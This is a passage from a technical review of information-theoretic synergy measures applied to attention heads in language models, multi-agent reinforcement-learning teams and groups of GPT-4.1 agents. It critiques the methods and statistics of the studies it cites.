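Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues let the intact model write a response, fed that response to the damaged model, and averaged the divergence between the two models' predictions over its tokens. If each model had written its own response, one early difference would have changed the text that followed, and every later comparison would have been between predictions about different texts.

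Researchers switched off attention heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of five random orders. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, predictions changed more when the most synergistic heads were switched off first. The same was true of the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite.

KL divergence measures any change in a model's output, including harmless changes. A damaged model that prefers "large" where the intact model prefers "big" has a positive divergence but is no worse. The second experiment therefore measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems with definite answers. The team added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 per cent of heads, the most redundant heads, or a random selection. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

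The team attributes the small effect of disturbing redundant heads to the robustness that redundancy provides. But redundancy protects information only while some copies survive. If ten heads hold the same bit, the model loses it only when all ten are disrupted. Adding noise to the most redundant heads all at once would probably disturb many copies. The small effect may therefore mean that these heads contribute little to mathematics, whether or not other heads hold the same information.

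### Are the random heads in the same layers?

The random heads in these experiments came from the whole model, while the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The study describes no control that matches the two groups by layer, so a difference between them could be due to their layers rather than their synergy. There is separate evidence that some middle layers are especially important for mathematics.

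The damage could also depend on how concentrated the disturbed heads are. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a quarter of the heads is 256, enough to fill eight layers. If the synergistic heads filled eight neighbouring layers, adding noise to them would disturb all the attention in that part of the model, whereas disturbing a random quarter would leave about 24 heads untouched in each layer. But concentration can't be the whole explanation, because the redundant heads also cluster, near the two ends of the model, and disturbing them did the least damage.

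A better control would choose heads at random, with as many from each layer as the synergistic group has. Another would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer. If the synergistic heads still mattered more, the difference could not be due to which layers they are in.

Even this would not establish that synergy is responsible. Under MMI, a head can rank as synergistic because it is predictable and unlike the others, as in the 30-head example. There may also be no other head that can do its job, so removing it would do more damage even if it combined no information. The neuron-removal experiments in small networks have the same weakness. Ranking heads by dissimilarity alone would show how much of the damage dissimilarity predicts.

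### Retraining half the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested whether synergistic heads are also the best ones to train. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model released in 2024. They trained the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the model attempted problems from MATH's training set, and training made successful attempts more likely. In the supervised version, it learned from worked solutions in the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. The team evaluated both versions on the MATH benchmark.

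With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half of the heads gave the highest accuracy. The differences were measured with Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, corrected for small samples. The synergistic heads' advantage was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Supervised training produced no significant differences.

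The comparison with random heads is demanding, because a random half of the heads contains about half of the synergistic ones. But five runs per group leave a lot of uncertainty. For a $g$ of 1.4, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.8, and an ordinary t-test gives $p\approx0.04$ before any correction for comparing three groups.

The difference from redundant heads is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs. However, $g$ does not measure how much accuracy improved. If runs typically differed by half a percentage point, a $g$ of 5.0 would mean an improvement of less than 3 points.

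For each reinforcement-learning run, the team reported the best of six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000, chosen by accuracy on MATH itself, which makes the reported accuracies too high. If a run's accuracy varied randomly by about 1 point between checkpoints, its best score would average about 1.3 points above its typical score.

This would favour a group whose accuracy varied more, or peaked and then declined. It doesn't necessarily favour the synergistic heads, because all three groups would gain equally if their accuracy varied equally.

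Choosing the best checkpoint can also inflate $g$ by making runs look more alike. In the extreme case where runs differ only through independent random variation between checkpoints, the best score of six varies across runs only about 64 per cent as much as the score at a single checkpoint. A $g$ of 0.9 at the final checkpoint would then become 1.4, even though the difference between the groups stayed the same. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing one with a separate set of problems, would avoid this.

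The team explains the contrast between the two kinds of training by citing work that found reinforcement learning promotes generalisation and supervised training promotes memorisation. On this view, the synergistic heads help only when the model has to generalise. But the two versions differed in training data as well as method, so either could explain the contrast. Finding a significant result in only one version also doesn't show that the two versions differ, especially with five runs per group.

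The reinforcement-learning experiment also tested only a narrow kind of generalisation, from some MATH problems to others. It didn't test whether training synergistic heads helps on new kinds of task. Selecting heads by synergy again partly selects for layer, so training randomly chosen heads from the same layers would show whether the synergy ranking adds anything.

### A second team removes heads

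Zhang and colleagues repeated the removal experiment with a few changes. They used the same two ΦID terms, but subtracted the redundancy score from the synergy score instead of converting both to ranks first. They calculated the scores from responses to ten questions in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and measured how removal changed accuracy on GSM8K.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and three sizes of Qwen 3, all released in 2024 or 2025. Accuracy generally fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they removed the most redundant heads first. They report that removing synergistic heads first consistently lowered accuracy faster than removing redundant heads first, and typically faster than random removal.

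The experiment excluded the first and last layers, so the comparison doesn't depend on heads that handle the model's immediate input or output. But the random heads still came from all the remaining layers. Llama 3.1 comes closest to controlling for location, because its synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers instead of forming one block in the middle. The removal results also held in Llama 3.1, which makes location a less convincing explanation, although the numbers of heads in each layer were still not matched.

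The replication makes it more likely that removing heads with high synergy scores does disproportionate damage in these model families. It adds less support for the interpretation, because it also relied on output norms and MMI.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence about the middle layers that does not depend on ΦID. They gave models word sequences that follow the same pattern in different vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". For each layer, they trained a simple classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what the layer adds to the model's internal state, then tested it on the other vocabulary. Classifiers trained on the middle layers transferred best. At about the same depths, it became harder to recover which word the model had just read.

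In another test, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. Both results suggest that middle layers are important for processing abstract relations. If so, there is reason to expect that removing middle-layer heads would do damage however they were selected, which makes it more important to have a control that removes other heads from the same layers.

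### Synergy as a joint effect of removal

Another approach defines synergy by the interventions themselves. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) examined ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Anna". The score was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

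They replaced a head's output with its average output on other sentences, which removes what the head has to contribute about the sentence at hand. With ten heads, there are 1,024 combinations of intact and disabled heads, and they tried them all with five sets of prompts. Let $b(C)$ be the logit difference when the heads in $C$ are intact. For two further heads $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$\Delta_{ij}(C)=b(C\cup\{i,j\})-b(C\cup\{i\})-b(C\cup\{j\})+b(C).$$

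This is positive if restoring both heads helps more than the sum of restoring each separately. It is $1$ if neither head raises the score alone but both together raise it by 1, and $-1$ if either head alone raises the score by 1 and both together also raise it by 1. The pair's synergy is the highest positive value across all 256 settings of the other eight heads, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative value, so a pair can have both in different settings.

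The removal test measures synergy in the model's raw score, not bits, and can give the opposite result from Shannon synergy. Suppose one head finds a piece of information and passes it to a second head, which writes it to the output. The heads are redundant by PID because they carry the same information, but synergistic by the removal test because the model needs both to answer.

The ten heads have five roles in the task. Previous-token heads attend to the preceding word, and induction heads use earlier occurrences of a pattern. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads suppress it, and name-movers copy the remaining name to the output. Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads.

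| Pair of heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Two S-inhibition | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
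| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The most stable result is the strong synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads, which would be expected if S-inhibition heads use the output of induction heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads tend towards redundancy in both analyses, which is consistent with their being alternative ways to detect the repeated name.

Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but their ten-head results show more synergy than redundancy for both name-movers and S-inhibition heads. Redundancy narrowly exceeds synergy only in the larger analysis. They also name a pair with one induction head and one S-inhibition head as the most synergistic, with a net value of 0.193, but the average for all four such pairs is 0.380. An average can't exceed the largest value, so one of these figures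 must be wrong.

The average synergy among the four S-inhibition heads fell from 0.200 in the smaller analysis to 0.148 in the larger one. The larger analysis includes, in principle, every setting from the smaller one, so the highest value for any pair should not fall. With 26 heads, there are about 67 million combinations, so the larger analysis probably used a sample that missed some important ones.

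### Heads that single-head tests miss

Aghilar and colleagues emphasise three heads that appear unimportant when tested alone. They measured the gain from restoring each head while the other nine stayed disabled, and compared it with the head's largest gain in any setting. The difference is the head's own synergy.

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Largest gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.235 | 0.783 | 1.018 |
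| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.052 | 0.534 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | 0.441 | 0.461 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect alone, but they help considerably when certain other heads are intact. Restoring head 10.0 alone makes the answer noticeably worse, so it is a less convincing example of a head that the test misses.

The test also puts heads like these at a disadvantage, because a name-mover near the end of a chain may receive little useful input if the earlier heads are disabled. A different single-head test, removing one head from an otherwise intact model, might reveal the importance of a head that does nothing alone. The finding supports testing heads in combination, but it doesn't show that every single-head test would miss such heads.

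The choice of score can also create apparent synergy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), calls two heads synergistic if removing both causes more disruption than the two separate removals added together. For three pairs, the joint disruption was 1.43 to 1.74 times that sum.

If the disruption is a KL divergence, as in the study's other removal tests, these ratios are weak evidence of synergy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If removing either of two heads shifts the predictions by the same small amount in the same direction, and removing both doubles that shift, the divergence is four times as large as for one head. That is twice the sum of the separate divergences, so the ratio would be 2 even though the shifts only add up.

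Papers also use "redundant" inconsistently. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, calls heads "redundant" when their total information is negligible. In PID, a head with no information has no redundancy.

### Can middle layers be pruned?

Researchers have pruned middle layers with little loss of performance on many benchmarks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues think this is because those benchmarks need little integration. If they are right, pruning should reduce performance more on tasks that need more of it, such as mathematics.

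Other studies support the prediction that damage depends on the task. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed single layers from versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing critical layers cut mathematical accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent, while the largest drops in factual recall were 10 to 30 per cent.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers severely reduced performance on GSM8K and a programming benchmark but left summarisation mostly intact. Removing layers near the middle substantially reduced accuracy in simple arithmetic, even when the model did not have to write out an answer.

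The multiple-choice format is another reason that benchmarks can make pruning look safer than it is. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looked at questions that a model could answer both in its own words and by multiple choice before pruning. Afterwards, the model often failed to produce the answer but could still pick it from a list. The questions were the same in both formats, so the apparent safety need not come from choosing questions that require little integration.

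*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing either early or middle layers from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, so mathematics does not depend only on the middle layers. Removing early layers caused moderate losses of up to 6 percentage points.

These pruning studies removed whole layers, including the MLPs that the synergy rankings of heads leave out, and did not test whether synergy predicts the damage. There is also no independent measure of how much integration each benchmark requires, so the reply risks becoming circular, since any task the model still performs well after pruning can be said to need little integration. Researchers could avoid this by using artificial tasks in which they control how many pieces of information the answer depends on, and predicting before they prune which tasks the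 model will get worse at most.

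## What has been found in teams trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that bring it more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, and the members of a cooperative team usually receive the same reward. During training, agents can often use information about one another, but afterwards each has to act on what it can observe itself.

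No published study seems to apply PID, ΦID, O-information or the practical criterion to a team trained by reinforcement learning, with the agents as the parts. Some work uses the terms "synergistic behavior" or "high-order interactions", but not to mean a part of an information decomposition. *Intrinsic Motivation for Encouraging Synergistic Behavior* (2020) rewards agents for joint actions whose effect differs from that of the same actions done separately, one after another. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes interactions between agents in the function that estimates a team's future reward. *FlowMAS* (2026) introduces PID, but to guide a system that learns how to arrange agents in a workflow.

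The closest evidence comes from a simulation of agents that learn to signal to each other, and from the hidden neurons of single agents.

### Groups with two codes

In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 agents that learned both whom to visit and how to communicate. In each interaction, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two actions. Both are rewarded if the action suits the state, and agents become more likely to repeat rewarded choices. Fulker and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times, for a million rounds each.

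Some agents formed homogeneous groups, in which everyone used the same code. But 87 per cent of runs also produced a hybrid group with two types of agent. One type sends signal 1 in state 1 and signal 2 in state 2, but interprets the signals it receives the other way round. The second type reverses both rules. Communication always succeeds between agents of different types but fails within a type, so the agents learned to visit only the other type.

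Fulker and colleagues note that an outsider who sees a signal gets 1 bit of information about the receiver's action in an ideal homogeneous group, and 0 bits in an ideal, balanced hybrid group. They derived these values from the strategies rather than estimating them from the simulated signals. They did not calculate synergy, although Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, cites their work as evidence that higher-order structure can arise among agents that learn by reinforcement.

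In an ideal hybrid group, the action is the XOR of the signal and the sender's type, which gives 1 bit of synergy. In a homogeneous group, the signal alone carries the whole bit, so there is no synergy.

Both groups still communicate perfectly. The synergy reflects how hard the code is for an outsider to interpret without knowing who is sending. It exists only because the calculation pools signals from both types of sender. A receiver in the hybrid group deals with only one type, so it has nothing to combine.

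### Single agents and untrained groups

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, applied ΦID to reinforcement learning, but the parts they studied were the 64 hidden neurons of a single agent. They trained agents in six environments, with tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each environment, they ran every combination of two learning algorithms and two network designs ten times. They split the neurons into two groups, averaged the activity in each group, and calculated what amounts to the emergence capacity of the two averages.

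In all six environments, this measure of emergence in the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any one of five simpler metrics, such as entropy and autocorrelation. The five metrics combined predicted it better than emergence in four environments and worse in one. Adding emergence to the five improved the prediction in three environments and did not worsen it in the others. If the predictions pooled runs from both algorithms, the metrics could predict reward partly by indicating which algorithm trained the agent.

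If Pigozzi and Levin used MMI, as is common with Gaussian estimates, their method is also unusually prone to the two-bit copy problem, because they looked for the split whose halves share the least information.

Researchers have applied the practical criterion $\Psi$ to groups of moving agents, but the agents followed fixed rules and did not learn. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) examines simulated flocks in which each bird steers by its neighbours. The flock that scored highest depended on how $\Psi$ was corrected for redundancy. Without correction, $\Psi$ was highest for flocks between rigid order and disorder, and negative for birds that barely avoided one another and circled together. Correcting for the simplest kind of redundancy made the circling flock count as emergent too. With the full correction, $\Psi$ was highest for the most rigid movement and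 fell as collective behaviour weakened.

The choice of macro signal matters as much. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a positive $\Psi$ for the centre of mass of a set of random walkers, and a larger one when the walkers do not interact. The total of the ten independent signals also passes the practical criterion. A positive $\Psi$ for the centre of a trained swarm would therefore be poor evidence that the swarm had learned to coordinate through training.

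### Rewarding mutual information

Researchers who train teams more often use ordinary mutual information, either to monitor the agents or as part of the training reward. *Learning to Advise and Learning from Advice in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) monitors agents by estimating the mutual information between an agent's internal representation of its teammates' actions and the actions they actually take. The estimate rose during training, broadly in line with the team's reward. But teammates can be equally predictable whether they copy an agent or complement its actions.

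An early method that rewards mutual information has the same ambiguity. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) starts from a problem that independent agents cannot solve. Two cars meet at a junction, and each should go half the time while the other stops. If each car decides randomly and independently, sometimes both will go. If both see the same random signal, such as a coin flip, they can agree that one goes on heads and the other on tails.

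Agents might ignore a random signal, so the method adds a term to the training objective that encourages them to use it. Writing $Z$ for the signal, $S$ for the state of the environment and $A_1,\ldots,A_n$ for the agents' actions, the term is

$$I(Z;A_1,\ldots,A_n|S)=H(A_1,\ldots,A_n|S)-H(A_1,\ldots,A_n|Z,S).$$

The term is large when the team's actions vary a lot overall but are predictable from the signal. In practice, a second network is trained to reconstruct the signal from the agents' actions, and the agents are rewarded for making the signal easier to reconstruct. When agents choose their actions at random from learned probabilities, Chen and colleagues give the second network the agents' last hidden layers instead of their actions. The agents could then increase the term by storing the signal in those layers, even if the signal had no effect on their actions.

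The term gives the same score to shared and complementary behaviour. The mutual information is 1 bit whether the cars always do opposite things, as the signal instructs, or always do the same thing, because swapping the names of one car's actions does not change the probabilities. Riedl and Rosas object more generally that mutual information conflates synergy with redundancy, but PID would not separate these two behaviours either. In both, each car's action reveals the whole signal, so the actions carry 1 bit of redundant information about it and no synergy, even when they complement each other in the everyday sense.

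The term can even favour bad coordination. If the signal consists of two coin flips and each car follows a different one, the mutual information rises to 2 bits, but both cars go a quarter of the time. Only the reward from the environment discourages this.

### A policy that can be decomposed

One of the tasks used by Chen and colleagues is simple enough to decompose by hand, although they did not measure synergy or redundancy. Two teams of two play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each agent chooses "access" or "yield". If both agents yield, their team plays rock. If only the second accesses, the team plays paper, and if only the first does, it plays scissors. If both access, the team plays a fourth move called "well", which is never better than paper. The best policy is to play rock, paper and scissors equally often and never play "well". Agents that choose independently cannot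 do this, because if each sometimes chooses "access", they will sometimes choose it at the same time.

After training, the agents had divided the possible signals into three zones of roughly equal probability, one for each good move. In a four-round version, teams with a signal beat independent teams.

In the ideal version of this policy, the first agent's action shows whether the signal is in the scissors zone, and the second agent's shows whether it is in the paper zone. This has the same structure as Williams and Beer's example with a three-valued variable, so under both $I_{\min}$ and MMI the actions carry some redundant and some synergistic information about the zone.

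But redundancy can't be smaller than synergy in this design. Once two agents have seen the signal and the state, they choose their actions separately, which means that in any given state

$$\text{Syn}-\text{Red}=-I(A_1;A_2).$$

The more closely a common signal ties the two agents' actions together, the more redundancy exceeds synergy.

The method helped only slightly in a harder task. Chen and colleagues trained predators to catch faster prey, adding the signal to a standard algorithm called MADDPG. The scores below increase with the number of catches and are averages over ten random seeds against prey trained with ordinary MADDPG.

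| Predators | 2 against 2 | 4 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 3.07 | 41.3 |
| With signal, without mutual-information term | 3.14 | 39.6 |
| With signal and mutual-information term | 3.32 | 42.2 |

If the ranges reported with these scores are standard deviations, the full method's lead over each alternative is about one standard error or less. The evidence is stronger for prey in the larger game, where the full method reduced the MADDPG predators' score from 41.3 to 37.3.

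### Two agents that must act differently

A direct study of a trained team would need a target variable, and the most obvious choice, the reward, can give a misleading result. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. The reward is the XOR of their actions, so while they act at random, the actions have 1 bit of synergy about the reward, even though the agents have not learned anything.

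If the agents learn to differ more often while each still chooses 0 half the time, one action alone still carries no information about the reward, so all the information is synergy under any non-negative decomposition. This synergy equals the entropy of the reward, which falls as success becomes more certain.

| Success rate | Synergy about the reward (bits) | Mutual information between actions (bits) |
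|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

A team that always succeeds always receives the same reward, so nothing can carry information about the reward. A researcher who measured only synergy about the reward would conclude that training had destroyed the team's coordination. Dividing synergy by the total information doesn't help, because the result is 100 per cent at every success rate below perfection and undefined at perfection, where both quantities are zero.

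The mutual information between actions describes this case better, but only because each agent keeps using both actions. The pair could also succeed with fixed roles, one agent always choosing 0 and the other always choosing 1. Their actions would then have no mutual information, because neither ever varies. *An information-theoretic approach to self-organisation* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways in which a group's joint entropy can fall: its members may become less random individually, or they may become correlated. It counts only the second as self-organisation and calls the first "mere dissipation". By that standard, two agents with fixed roles would not count as self-organised, even though they divide the labour perfectly.

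Another possible target is the pair's joint next action, as in emergence capacity. The result then depends on how the agents manage to differ.

| How the pair always succeeds | Mutual information between actions | Information about the reward | Information about the joint next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapping actions every round | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit, all redundant |
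| Following a new shared coin flip each round | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

All three pairs do the task perfectly without any synergy about either target, so zero synergy is not evidence that a team is uncoordinated.

A useful target has to keep varying when the team does well. In a chase, for example, the prey's next position would be a better target than whether the predators catch it, since good predators nearly always will. Researchers who compare teams at different stages of training should also report the target's entropy at each stage, because synergy cannot exceed it.

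The choice of measurement also depends on whether researchers want to describe the task or the team. The 1 bit of synergy between random actions comes entirely from the reward rule, so researchers could recover it at any stage of training by replacing the agents' actions with random ones. To learn about the team, they could change one agent's action and see whether its partner adjusts in the next round, as it should if it is reacting to that agent rather than filling a fixed role.

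## Do groups of language-model agents show synergy?

Riedl applied information decomposition to whole groups of language-model agents in a study that appeared in October 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The groups showed some signs of synergy under all three prompts tested. Prompting the agents to think about one another made the groups' behaviour more predictable, but the evidence of synergy was weakest under that prompt on two measures.

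### A game that identical agents lose

In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there are. After each round they all receive the same message, "too high" or "too low". Psychologists developed the game to study coordination in human groups.

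An agent playing alone could use binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding the half that the feedback rules out. Suppose the target is 84 and ten agents all do this.

| Round | Each agent's guess | Sum | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | too low |
| 4 | 9 | 90 | too high |
| 5 | 7 | 70 | too low |
| 6 | 8 | 80 | too low |

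Each agent now has evidence that 8 is too low and 9 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. If they all keep making the same guess, the sum will keep alternating between 80 and 90. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so to reach 84 some agents have to guess differently, for example with six guessing 8 and four guessing 9.

A group can win this game without coordinating, so winning alone is not evidence of synergy. If each of the ten agents independently flips a coin to choose between 8 and 9, exactly four choose 9 in about 21 per cent of rounds, which makes the total 84. The group then has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting 84 within ten rounds.

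Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent. The main experiment used groups of ten, which seemed to be the hardest size, at a temperature of 1.

### Three prompts

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

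- **Plain.** The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own past guesses and the feedback on them. It also told the agent to start with binary search.
- **Persona.** Each agent also received a short biography. One was a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music and mentors refugee children in coding.
- **Persona and theory of mind.** Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think. Besides a biography, each agent received an instruction to think step by step about what the others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust its own guess to complement the group.

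Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

All three prompts recommend the strategy that fails when every agent follows it, so the oscillation in the plain condition is partly a result of agents following the prompt. The theory-of-mind prompt tells agents to complement one another, so a division of labour under it would not be spontaneous. It is also the only prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, so a control in which agents reason step by step about their own guesses would show how much of the theory-of-mind prompt's effect comes from thinking about other agents.

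The content of the biographies seems to have mattered little. GPT-4.1 wrote twenty of them, and each group received a random ten. Neither the presence of particular personas nor their overall diversity predicted a group's synergy. But any two groups shared five personas on average, so the groups may have been too similar to reveal an effect.

### What Riedl measured

Each agent is one part, and its state is its guess minus an equal share of the target (8.4 in the example). The macro signal is the group's error, which is the sum of the guesses minus the target. For the practical criterion, the target variable is the group's error in the next round. For emergence capacity, the target variable is the joint next state of two agents, and each group's score is the median over its 45 pairs.

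Riedl sorted each variable's values into two bins, roughly the upper and lower halves, and looked one round ahead. If an agent's median guess is 8.5, a move from 25 to 12 stays in the same bin, but a move from 9 to 8 changes bins. Two bins suit a group oscillating around the target. They also keep the number of possible combinations small, which matters because the games were short, with about 23 per cent ending before the tenth round.

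To correct for small-sample bias, Riedl removed each agent's linear trend over time and recalculated the measures on shuffled data. Riedl shuffled each game by cutting it into blocks of two consecutive rounds and rearranging the blocks in the same order for all agents. The corrected score is the real value minus the median of the shuffled values.

The main analysis of emergence capacity used $I_{\min}$, although Riedl and Rosas later describe it as using MMI. With either redundancy function, two agents that ignore each other can have positive synergy if each agent's guesses are predictable from its own past.

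### Evidence of synergy in each condition

| Measure in GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above zero after correction | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with individually significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity above zero after correction | highly significant | highly significant | p = 0.099 |
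| $I_3$ above zero after correction | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $G_3$ after correction | slightly positive, p = 0.026 | about zero | about zero |
| Groups whose agents differ consistently | fewest | more | most |

After correction, the practical criterion was above zero in all three conditions, but the median across all 600 groups was small, at 0.073. Some groups may have scored above zero only because their real value was less negative than the shuffled ones. With two bins, the uncorrected criterion cannot exceed 1 bit, yet the highest corrected score was 4.88, so the median for that group's shuffled data must have been −3.88 or lower.

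When each group was tested separately, only about 3.5 per cent had a practical criterion significantly above the shuffled data at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of all the groups, nevertheless gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results are possible if many groups fell slightly short of significance. But if a group is assigned a p-value of zero whenever none of its shuffled datasets reaches the real value, one such group is enough to make the combined result significant.

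Emergence capacity gives stronger evidence for single groups, about 32 per cent of which were individually significant. Riedl's main text describes it as significantly above its null model across conditions, but the appendix gives a marginal p-value of 0.099 for the theory-of-mind condition. Some later checks with different bins and baselines change which conditions are significant.

### Predictable triplets

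Riedl also measured how much three agents together reveal about the next group error $V'$:

$$I_3 = I(X_i,X_j,X_k;V').$$

A second measure compares the triplet with its most informative pair:

$$G_3 = I_3-\max\{I(X_i,X_j;V'),\,I(X_i,X_k;V'),\,I(X_j,X_k;V')\}.$$

If the next error depends on whether an odd number of the three agents guessed high, and each guess is independent and equally likely to be high or low, $I_3$ and $G_3$ are both 1 bit, because no pair of agents carries any information about the error. If all three agents carry the same bit about the next error, $I_3$ is still 1 bit but $G_3$ is zero. A positive $G_3$ does not prove synergy, because the third agent may have unique information. But if the true value of $G_3$ is zero, the three agents have no three-way synergy about the group error.

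$I_3$ was close to zero in the plain and persona conditions. In the theory-of-mind condition, $I_3$ was clearly positive but $G_3$ stayed near zero. Riedl concludes that pairwise alignment, rather than more complex interaction among three agents, makes these groups stable. On this account, agents adjust to the group total rather than to particular partners because they only receive feedback about the group. Riedl describes the result as robust but redundant.

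Calling the information "pairwise" may be too strong, because $G_3$ only shows that a third agent adds little to the best pair. The best single agent might predict the group error just as well as that pair. Subtracting the best single agent's information from the best pair's would test this.

A high $I_3$ also doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are coordinating well. When all ten agents swing between 8 and 9 together, the group is stuck, but any one agent's guess is enough to predict the next group error. The uncorrected $I_3$ is therefore 1 bit, and $G_3$ is zero.

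Riedl's correction would reduce the value for this pattern to zero. Shuffling an alternating series in blocks of two leaves it unchanged, so the shuffled data would also have an $I_3$ of 1 bit. The near-zero values in the other two conditions are therefore ambiguous. Riedl interprets them as a sign of chaotic, uncoordinated groups, but perfectly regular oscillation would give the same result.

A corrected $I_3$ above zero requires a pattern lasting longer than two rounds, such as agents guessing high for several rounds and then low for several. The theory-of-mind prompt seems to have produced more of these patterns, which fits Riedl's description of those groups as more stable. Riedl also reports "Total Stability", which is $I_3$ divided by the entropy of the group error. The results are almost the same but add little evidence, because sorting the error into two equal bins fixes the divisor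 at about 1 bit.

Riedl and Rosas cite the experiment as evidence that theory-of-mind prompting shifts coordination "toward synergy dominance", but the GPT-4.1 results don't support this. Adding the theory-of-mind instruction to personas more than halved the share of groups with significant emergence capacity, and it produced no detectable gain from triplets over pairs.

### Do the agents take on different roles?

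Riedl looked for stable differences between agents by fitting three statistical models to each group's guesses. The first included only round-to-round changes that affected all agents. The second also gave each agent its own average level, and the third added a separate trend over time for each agent. Riedl counted a group as differentiated if either addition significantly improved the fit. Personas increased the number of differentiated groups, and the theory-of-mind instruction increased it further.

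Copies of one model that start with identical prompts can diverge because their outputs are partly random and each agent's later prompts include its own past guesses. An agent that guesses 9 early on sees a different history from one that guessed 8, and the difference can persist. Riedl attributes differentiation in the plain condition to such noise and temporary drift, and argues that personas make the differences more stable.

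The agents' written reasoning shows that they were thinking about each other, but not always that they understood the game. One agent in the theory-of-mind condition reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely." Another expected its partners to choose numbers on either side of its own and so close in on the target. Only the sum of the guesses matters in this game, so any benefit from spreading out comes from the guesses no longer being identical. Covering a range of numbers would itself help only if each guess were a separate attempt to hit the target.

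### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, all released in 2024 or 2025, and reports running 100 groups per model and condition. Each cell below lists the results for the plain, persona and theory-of-mind conditions, in that order.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 11 / 14 / 5.5 | 53 / 59 / 61 | 60 / 75 / 71 | 51 / 71 / 58 |
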